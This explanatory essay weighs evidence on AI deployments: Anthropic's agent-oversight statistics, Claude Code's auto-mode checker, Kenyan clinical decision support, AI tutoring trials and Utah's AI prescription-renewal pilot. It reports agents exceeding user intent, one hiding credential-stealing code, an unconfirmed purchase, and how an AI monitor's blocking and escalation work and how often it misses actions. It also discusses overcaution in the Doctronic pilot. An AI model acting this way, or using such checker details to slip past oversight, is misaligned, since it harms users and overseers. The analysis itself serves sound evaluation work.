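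About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and these included actions that were not necessarily dangerous, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

Few groups of actions scored high on both risk and autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. One exception was hiding code in ordinary-looking software to steal access keys, which scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

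Harder tasks had less human oversight. Some human involvement was visible in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

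That is plausible, but interruptions are a weak measure of how closely users watch the agent. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. The agent provided some of the oversight by stopping to ask questions, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

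The study covers only Anthropic's models, and one of them, Claude, assigned the scores. Checks by hand showed that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

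Counting individual actions is a more serious limit for the four-part test, because a coding agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times as much as an agent that makes one consequential decision about a patient. Anthropic also left out groups of actions that came from too few customers, so a single hospital running an unsupervised agent might meet all four conditions and never appear in the results.

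Newer figures from Claude Code suggest that approving single actions has become largely a formality. According to Anthropic, by August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Yet the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) had already noted that people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests and prefer to use their judgement on the overall strategy. A person who reads one plan carefully may provide more oversight than one who approves 100 commands, though the agent can still run a bad command while carrying out a good plan.

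### Negligence and cost-cutting

Low oversight may also reflect carelessness or cost-cutting. Rabanser and colleagues list agents that developers had judged capable in internal assessments but that then failed in use. OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. In both cases, an evaluator would have been wrong to treat the lack of checks as a sign of quality.

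Low oversight should count as evidence of a large positive impact only if it follows a good record on the same kind of cases, checked by reviewers who were catching errors. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, for example, reduces review in stages.

Inattentive reviewers make a system look better than it is. If reviewers report one error per 1,000 outputs but catch only 13.6% of the errors they see, the actual rate is about seven per 1,000. An organisation may then use the low reported rate to justify removing the reviewers. Dividing the reported rate by the share of planted errors that reviewers catch gives a rough estimate of the actual rate.

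A wish to save money doesn't invalidate a record, since nearly everyone who reduces checking hopes to save something. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a program approves Claude Code's actions, the default for new sessions on several of its plans. It had a commercial motive, since business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. But it had also spent months testing auto mode against human approval, with outside firms involved in some of the tests, and an evaluator can examine those tests whatever the motive was.

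### When a program does the checking

Auto mode raises another objection. If an automatic check replaces the person, perhaps people have come to trust the checker and not the model.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the checker as a second language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass checks the flagged actions again. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person. In early tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It allowed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

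By August the checker was blocking 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

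Adding human review to the checker would have caught few additional commands in that study. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the checker allowed, and counting those refusals would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused about 15% of the commands that the checker blocked, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

When a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof, nobody needs to trust the model that wrote it. The same applies to software libraries with machine-checked security proofs, provided that people have correctly stated what the proofs should show. In such cases, there is a good case that low human oversight reflects trust in the checker rather than the model, and that the model deserves credit only for finding something that passed.

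The opposing argument is that the checks are part of the deployment, and society gains or loses from what the whole system does. Also, few checkers cover everything. Auto mode looks for dangerous actions but doesn't check whether the agent's code calculates a payroll correctly. If no test or person checks that, the user is trusting the model. And where the checker is itself a language model, as in auto mode, people are relying on a language model on either view.

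Each answer is right about different errors. For each kind of harmful error, an evaluator should ask whether the checker can reject it and, if so, how often it does. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action once in 10,000 tasks and the checker misses 17% of those attempts. About one task in 59,000 then ends in a dangerous action, a rate that reflects both how rarely the agent attempts the action and how often the checker stops it. For errors that the checker can't detect, protection depends entirely on how rarely the agent makes them.

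For high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves instead of using auto mode.

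## Weighing the benefit and reaching a verdict

Suppose the clinics' message sorter meets all four conditions. It rarely misses an urgent message, it handles 100,000 messages in six months, a miss could kill someone, and nobody reads the messages it marks "routine". This shows that the clinics and their patients rely on the sorter, but not that patients are better off than when a nurse read the messages.

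About 1,000 of those messages are urgent. If the sorter misses one in 100, it finds 990 emergencies. A nurse who misses one in 50 would have found 980, so the sorter finds ten more than the nurse would, although the clinics can truthfully announce that it found 990. The net benefit is the sorter's gains minus its harms and costs, measured against the comparator. The gains are the ten extra emergencies and the value of sorting weekend messages before Monday. The harms and costs are the cost of the system and any new harm, such as same-day appointments going to people who could have waited.

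### Kinds of evidence

Evidence of net benefit is only as strong as its account of what would have happened without the system. The table ranks five common kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | For the clinics' sorter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | A coin toss decides which clinics get the sorter | Often too small to detect rare harms |
| Staggered rollout | Three clinics start each month, and the others serve as the comparison until their turn | The best-run clinics may volunteer to go first |
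| Before-and-after comparison | Missed emergencies this spring against last spring | Other things changed too, such as the head nurse |
| Usage count | 100,000 messages sorted | No information about patients' health |
| Testimonial | A patient says the sorter saved her life | Nobody collects stories from the patients it missed |

The ranking isn't strict. A before-and-after comparison of a million messages may reveal more about rare harms than a trial with 50, and a staggered rollout becomes a randomised trial if the clinics draw lots for the order in which they start.

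### AI advice to clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has produced nearly every kind of evidence in the table. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for a year. In 2019 and 2020 Penda added rule-based reminders to its electronic records, and within a year its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the software's effect. In 2024 it added a language model that clinicians could ask for feedback. They used it in about 60% of visits, but that figure doesn't measure whether the advice helped.

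The next version, AI Consult, ran automatically. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the clinician's notes during the visit and returned a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians still made every decision and could ignore a yellow signal, but they had to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. For the other half, it ran silently so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

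Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study's figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, or one fewer error for every 14 visits.

This result also depended on how Penda introduced the model. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been chance, and clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Another network that bought the same model without the coaching might see much less improvement.

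The ratings warrant caution. The doctors saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than chance about whether it contained an error. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

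*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested whether patients did better when their clinicians had AI Consult. It randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and between clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That description leaves out the unadjusted rate, which was slightly higher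 with the tool.

The trial is consistent with the earlier study. Reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians with AI Consult. Doctors in the first study had found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about one in 50 patients in the trial had a treatment failure. So most of the errors AI Consult prevents probably wouldn't have caused a measurable failure within two weeks. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

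Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted Njeri to check the boy's heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The story shows that the tool can help a patient a great deal, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens or how often an alert misleads a clinician. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice and rated 4% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

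No serious harm in the trial appeared to result from the tool. By the rule of three, finding no such harm among the 4,693 patients in the AI group is still compatible with a rate of about one patient in 1,560. At that rate, there would be roughly 250 cases a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, excluding training, coaching and maintenance, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

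The two studies are strong evidence that AI Consult improves clinicians' decisions, but weak evidence that it improves patients' health. They don't show what would happen if the model decided alone. Clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the red-alert advice, and the experts thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. The clinicians may therefore have missed some of the tool's benefit, though they may also have protected patients from the 4% of advice that was bad.

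### Two trials in universities

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors built coaches that asked questions before giving answers, tools that supplied unlimited practice problems, and role-plays with simulated managers or customers. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start immediately or one term later, then compared how each group's exam scores had changed from earlier years. Students could not use AI in the exams.

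Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers analysed whole classes and by 0.32 when they analysed individual students. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval for the class-level result runs from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true gain could be tiny or very large. The trial was too small to show which of the designs worked.

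Engagement and satisfaction did not measurably change, so a university that tracked only attendance and course evaluations would have missed the gain. A university could also see a gain where there is none. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports evidence that students can think they are learning more with AI when they are not.

Another trial found harm. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave some of 2,379 undergraduates at a US university access to an AI tutor built into their courses. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online course system by 0.90. Final grades may partly reflect participation, so they measure learning less directly than a supervised exam would. Even so, the tutor seems to have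 replaced work students would otherwise have done.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, found 52 studies that could support claims about cause and effect, up from 20 in March. According to Education Week, students generally learned more when they used AI for explanations or practice than when they used it to complete their work, but neither use helped consistently. A trial of one AI tutor is therefore poor evidence about another, even if both use the same model.

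### The economy as a whole

If language models were already doing a great deal of good, we might expect to see it in national statistics. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used a Federal Reserve model to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when combined with the accompanying stock market boom. Construction added so little partly because most of the equipment was imported.

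These figures describe spending on AI, which is a cost. Building a data centre raises GDP even if nobody uses it for anything worthwhile. The benefit would appear as higher productivity, which Furman left out of the estimates. Furman thinks that signs of a productivity gain exist but are "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues similarly found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that most companies still used AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably had earlier causes.

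National figures are too coarse to show whether any one deployment has a large benefit. A system worth $3 billion a year would add only about 0.01% to US GDP. But these figures are evidence against any claim that language models have already transformed the economy's output.

Job losses are a possible harm. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll data to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed jobs and grew by 10% in the less exposed ones, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. This left the exposed group 19% below its peers, compared with 13% a year earlier. The gap came from less hiring, and overall employment differed little between the two kinds of job.

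The researchers do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. According to InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), they caution that the gap narrows once they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI spread, and that national surveys show smaller differences. But the gap remains when they exclude technology companies, and it kept growing well after interest rates had peaked.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in summer 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking. Both findings could be right, since a graduate who can't get a junior programming job may take one in a shop and be worse off without being unemployed.

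### A break-even error rate

The tolerable failure rates calculated earlier from the stakes took no account of what a system gains when it works. To include it, let *b* be the gain from a correct case, *h* the cost of a harmful error and *e* the share of cases that end in one. Both *b* and *h* are differences from the comparator, here no service at all. The average case then yields

(1 − *e*) × *b* − *e* × *h*

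which is positive only if

*e* < *b* / (*b* + *h*)

If each correct case produces 100 units of benefit and each error causes 9,900 units of harm, the system breaks even at an error rate of 100/10,000, or 1%. If each error causes only 100 units of harm, the system can be wrong almost half the time and still do more good than harm.

The acceptable error rate is lower if the alternative is already good. Suppose a nurse does the same work with an error rate of 0.5%, and the system saves 10 per case in wages. Each additional error loses 10,000, because someone suffers the 9,900 loss and misses the gain of 100. The saving therefore offsets only one more error in 1,000 cases, and the break-even rate is 0.6%. A system with an error rate of 0.8% would be worth having where patients now get no help, but it would make things worse at this nurse's clinic.

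In practice *b* and *h* are rough estimates, especially when *h* includes a death, but the formula can still show how much the verdict depends on them. If a system's error rate is 0.1% and plausible values of *h* put the break-even rate anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the verdict is the same whichever of those values is right.

### When review is worth its cost

A person who reviews an output costs money in every case but prevents harm only in some. Let *p* be the rate of harmful errors before review, *d* the share that review catches in time and *c* the cost of one review. Review is worth its cost when

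*p* × *d* × *h* > *c*

Suppose 1% of outputs contain a harmful error, reviewers catch 70% of these errors, and each review costs $10. If an error costs $1,000, a review prevents $7 of harm on average, which is less than it costs. If an error costs $10,000, a review prevents $70 of harm on average. Review breaks even when an error costs about $1,430.

This gives an innocent explanation for low oversight. If the model improves until only 0.1% of its outputs contain a harmful error, reviewing an output where an error would cause 10,000 in harm again prevents only 7 in harm on average, and the operator has good reason to stop reviewing. The operator has equally good reason to stop if reviewers catch almost nothing, but the right response then may be to improve the review.

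The operator may also count only its own losses. If an error costs 10,000 but customers bear nine-tenths of that, the operator loses 1,000, so it no longer sees review as worthwhile, even though society would still gain 60 from each review.

Keeping the reviewer can make a deployment beneficial when it would otherwise have no net benefit. At the 1% break-even error rate in the earlier example, the system's gains and losses cancel out. With a reviewer who catches 70% of the errors and costs 10 per case, the average case yields about 59, even if a caught error yields nothing. The version with the reviewer therefore does more good, even though it relies less on the model.

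### Where averages mislead

Both rules use averages, which can conceal rare catastrophes. Suppose a system produces 100 units of benefit in an ordinary case, but one case in 10 million causes a disaster that does 2 billion units of harm. The disasters average 200 units of harm per case, so the system does a net 100 units of harm per case. Yet an operator with a million cases has about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster and recording an average benefit of 100 units. A judge has to estimate such risks from how the system could fail, because its record probably won't include a disaster.

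Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. Suppose an insurer's model saves 50 on each of 100,000 claims but wrongly rejects claims from 100 patients, who lose 20,000 each. The savings are 5 million and the losses 2 million, so the net benefit is 3 million. The insurer could compensate the patients in full and still come out ahead. If it doesn't, they bear the losses and get none of the savings. Young applicants may be in a similar position if AI is eliminating entry-level jobs while employers and their customers benefit.

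Even a benefit meant for everyone can be uneven. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 secondary school students in Sierra Leone, whose teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations on average, but stronger students gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. A government that wanted to help struggling students would be disappointed by this result, despite the average gain.

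For these reasons a judge should report the worst plausible loss and the net effect on each affected group beside the overall figure.

### Combining the conditions

Once a judge has measured the four conditions, there are three obvious ways to combine them.

The first way to reach a verdict is to set a threshold for each of the four criteria and require the deployment to pass them all. This prevents a huge user base from making up for poor reliability. It also limits wishful thinking, provided the judge sets the thresholds before seeing the results. King (2026), in *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, describes a project whose leaders were impressed by a chatbot for people trying to stop smoking but didn't know whether to release it. Published frameworks listed what to evaluate but not what score was good enough. King proposes that at least three experts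 review the answers to 100 questions and compare the result with a limit fixed in advance. Even if all 100 answers are acceptable, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, which might be acceptable for this chatbot but not for one that gives advice about insulin.

However, a pass-or-fail threshold doesn't show how far a system is from the limit. If the limit is one missed urgent message in 1,000, a system that misses one in 990 fails, and so does a system that misses half.

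A weighted score keeps more of the detail but lets a strength offset a dangerous weakness. Suppose a judge scores each condition out of ten, with ten for the least oversight. An unreliable system might get 2 for reliability and 10 for everything else, an average of 8. A reliable one with 9 for reliability, 7 for scale, 8 for stakes and 7 for low oversight averages only 7.75. Multiplying the scores would put the reliable system ahead, but the judge would still have to defend the choice of scale. Awarding points for high stakes is also odd, since a system doesn't become better when its mistakes become more dangerous.

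A profile reports each condition separately. This is one for AI Consult, using the figures from the two Penda studies:

| Part of the judgement | Finding |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Experts rated 92% of red-alert advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate |
| Scale | Up to 400,000 visits a year, all in one network |
| Stakes | High in some visits: wrong advice could lead a clinician to miss a serious illness |
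| Oversight | High: a clinician makes every decision |
| Net benefit | Better diagnoses and treatment plans; no demonstrated improvement in patients' health |

The profile is the most informative of the three, but it lets the judge emphasise whichever row supports the conclusion they prefer. It is probably best to publish the profile together with thresholds chosen beforehand, and to give separate verdicts on reliance and net benefit. AI Consult probably does some good, but it clearly fails the low-oversight condition, so it isn't a case of people trusting a model to work alone.

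### Large benefits without the four conditions

AI Consult suggests that a system can be useful without meeting all four conditions. A more dramatic example comes from mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

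This proof would be just as certain if Claude had failed a thousand times before producing it. The work was a single proof, so it was not done at scale. The stakes were also not high in the sense used here, because Lean would have rejected a false proof, and the failure would mainly have wasted time and computing power.

The break-even rule explains why unreliable sources of ideas can be so valuable. If a correct idea is worth a million and a wrong one costs 100 to test and discard, the break-even error rate is about 99.99%. Checking sometimes costs much more, as with drugs, but if a wrong idea costs a million to rule out and a right one is worth 100 million, the source still only has to be right about once in 100 attempts to break even.

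A defender of the four conditions could reply that Claude and Lean together are extremely reliable, since the checker is part of the deployment. That answers the point about reliability but not the points about scale and stakes. The better reply is to concede that the conditions are not necessary. They describe one way to produce a large benefit, in which people hand over important work and no longer have to watch it. A system that fails the test may still do a lot of good, so a judge should measure the benefit directly.

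### The four conditions without a benefit

A system can also meet all four conditions and do great harm. Suppose criminals run an agent that phones elderly people and talks them out of their savings. It works consistently and makes thousands of calls a day, each success can ruin someone, and nobody monitors the calls. Well-intentioned systems can do harm too. A homework assistant that always gives the right answer could reliably stop students from learning.

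One could defend the four conditions by counting a system as reliable only if it does what the people affected would want. This rules out the fraudulent agent, but only by making benefit part of the definition of reliability. The judge would then have to know whether the system was beneficial before deciding whether it was reliable, so the conditions would no longer provide independent evidence of benefit.

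A second defence is that people abandon systems that hurt them, so a harmful deployment wouldn't last. This is plausible for a shop owner who lets an agent pay suppliers, because the owner loses money when a payment goes wrong and will see the loss in the accounts. It is much less plausible for the insurer's rejected patients, who didn't choose the model and may not know it exists. Students can choose a homework assistant freely and still fail to notice how it harms them.

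The defence therefore works only where the people who decide to stop checking are also harmed by the errors and can see them. In such cases, long unsupervised use is evidence of benefit, though a trial would be better evidence. In other cases, the four conditions show how much people depend on a system, but anyone judging its impact needs separate evidence of whether it helps or harms those people.

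## A worked judgement: prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, an AI chatbot made by Doctronic decides whether patients can renew their prescriptions. Doctors currently check its decisions, and the state plans to reduce that checking in stages. The stakes, the plan for reducing oversight and some early results are public, so the pilot is a good case for trying the whole procedure.

### What the system may do

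A patient who has run out of tablets opens an account on Doctronic's website, proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what else the patient takes, and whether there are new side effects, allergies or illnesses. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The system is not allowed to start a treatment or change a dose.

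The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, all the parties signed in October 2025. It lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E to blood thinners. According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

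The law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, so Utah's licensing division has agreed not to enforce the relevant rules against Doctronic, or against a doctor who is merely the named prescriber on its renewals. The waiver covers only renewals and lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Injured patients can still sue.

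Most of the six facts that define a deployment are easy to establish here, but the system's version is not. The agreement doesn't specify a model release, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A system tuned this way would need new evidence, because the old results came from a more cautious version.

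### Three stages of review

The agreement reduces doctors' review as the number of patients grows.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ from the agreement on two of these points. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement specifies 250 patients in total. Its drug list has nine classes, so Becker's version would require doctors to review 2,250 prescriptions.

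The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs average about 1.3 patients per drug. The system could start renewing a drug on its own when no doctor has ever seen it renew that drug. If ten of the 250 patients take blood thinners and the system handles all ten correctly, it could still be wrong in up to 26% of blood thinner renewals.

The other disagreement is about stage two. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that stage, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for its 1,000 patients. The 10% figure fits stage three. If the system makes a particular mistake in one renewal out of 200, doctors who review 1,000 renewals should see it about five times, but if they review only 100, they are more likely than not to never see it.

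Reducing oversight in this order makes sense. Stage one protects patients while nobody knows how good the system is, and stage two still checks every decision, though a doctor no longer has to approve it first. But a stage-two review a few days later may come too late for a patient who is bleeding internally, and the monthly review in stage three may come after a patient has finished a 30-day supply.

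The weakest part of the plan is the rule for moving from one stage to the next. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but doesn't set a passing score. Officials will therefore have to decide what counts as good enough after they have seen the results.

Utah has since used the same three steps for other systems. One is Nolla Health's app, which prescribes acne treatments. A doctor must approve its prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and review them weekly, after they are issued, for the next 400, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The smaller numbers are easier to defend for this app because it can prescribe only eight creams and other skin treatments, whose most likely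 side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Stage one covers 250 patients and was still under way in August, so the results probably come from no more than 250 people, some of whom renewed several drugs. The last column of the table shows what the percentages would mean if there had been 200 cases.

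| Result | Share reported | If there were 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| The system recommended renewal | 72% of cases | 144 |
| The first doctor agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | 131 |
| The first or a second doctor agreed | 97% of recommended renewals | 140 |
| The system passed the case to a doctor | 28% of cases | 56 |
| The doctor thought this overly cautious | 31% of cases passed on | 17 |

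When the first doctor did not agree, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed the case and agreed with the system about two-thirds of the time. That left about 3% of recommended renewals that neither doctor would approve on the information available. With 144 recommendations, the true share could plausibly be from under 1% to about 7%.

The overly cautious decisions make up about 9% of all cases. These patients could have had their renewal at once but had to go through a doctor first. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. That is reasonable, as long as the delay doesn't leave anyone without medication.

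These figures are encouraging for a tool that works under a doctor, but they are weak evidence that the system could work alone. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which hopes to expand the service. They also judged each case from the information the system had gathered. If a patient did not mention a new kidney problem and the system's questions did not reveal it, the doctor would see the same incomplete record and probably agree with the renewal.

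This is a serious gap, because missing information may be the main danger in renewing a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its memorandum that pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected but not recent test results, a pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. A fairer test would give the reviewing doctor the patient's full medical record and compare the doctor's decision with the system's.

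The 97% figure is also generous, because only disagreements got a second review, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Suppose second doctors had also reviewed the renewals that the first doctor approved and had wanted more information in 5% of them. Both doctors would then have approved only about 86% of the system's recommendations.

Agreement between a doctor and a program doesn't measure patients' health either. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where its system and the doctors disagreed, and its ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Even if none of 250 patients had a serious incident, that result would be compatible with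 a true rate of up to 1.2%, by the rule of three. Some incidents may also go unreported, since a patient who has a bad reaction weeks later will probably go to a hospital and may never tell Doctronic.

Before the launch, the company's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its treatment plans matched doctors' plans 99.2% of the time. Both co-founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while whether a renewal is safe often depends on what has changed since the last prescription. So the 91% agreement on actual renewals is much more relevant, despite the small sample.

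### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

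The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a licensed doctor was reviewing every decision, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

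The state's reply is a good reason not to stop stage one, but it doesn't justify stages two and three. The board was worried about what happens once the system acts without a doctor's approval, and having a doctor involved now doesn't address that concern.

The board's argument also has a weakness, because it compares the system with a careful reassessment that many patients don't get. The state's memorandum points out that clinicians often work through refill requests in a queue, with little review of each patient. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the last quantity dispensed, without asking the prescriber. But the memorandum concedes that these comparisons don't fully defend Doctronic. A pharmacist meets the patient and may remember them, and a missing medical history matters most in long-term illness.

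The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, argued in a June letter to the board that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe for independent use. It also raised concerns about automation bias. Doctronic could measure this bias by planting errors for its doctors to catch, but the agreement doesn't require such a test.

The College opposes any move to autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence of safety. The state could learn a great deal about how the system would perform alone while doctors still approve every renewal, by enrolling more patients, using independent reviewers and giving them full medical records. This would cost money and delay the savings, but it would not expose patients to unchecked decisions.

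The state has responded to some of the criticism. In a May memorandum, its AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list and asking patients about signs of bleeding before renewing certain blood thinners. It also proposed requiring recent blood tests for some listed drugs, including the diuretic chlorthalidone. This is a little awkward, because the office defends the list in the same memorandum partly because it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. HealthDay reports that the state later dropped two drugs.

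In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, criticised the lack of plans for independent evaluation or for publishing results. The state has since published the five-month figures, begun an independent review and set up a working group with the board. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state also brought in outside evaluators when it launched three more pilots in October.

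In July Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated refills soon, but in October a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The published results still came from doctors in the programme. The agreement's original 12 months ended late in October, so the pilot can continue only under the one extension the agreement allows.

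### Scoring the pilot

The table gives a verdict on each part of the test as of late 2026.

| Part of the judgement | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Not shown | A small sample, reviewed by the company's own doctors |
| Scale | Not met | Probably a few hundred patients at most |
| Stakes | High for some drugs | A wrong decision about a blood thinner can kill |
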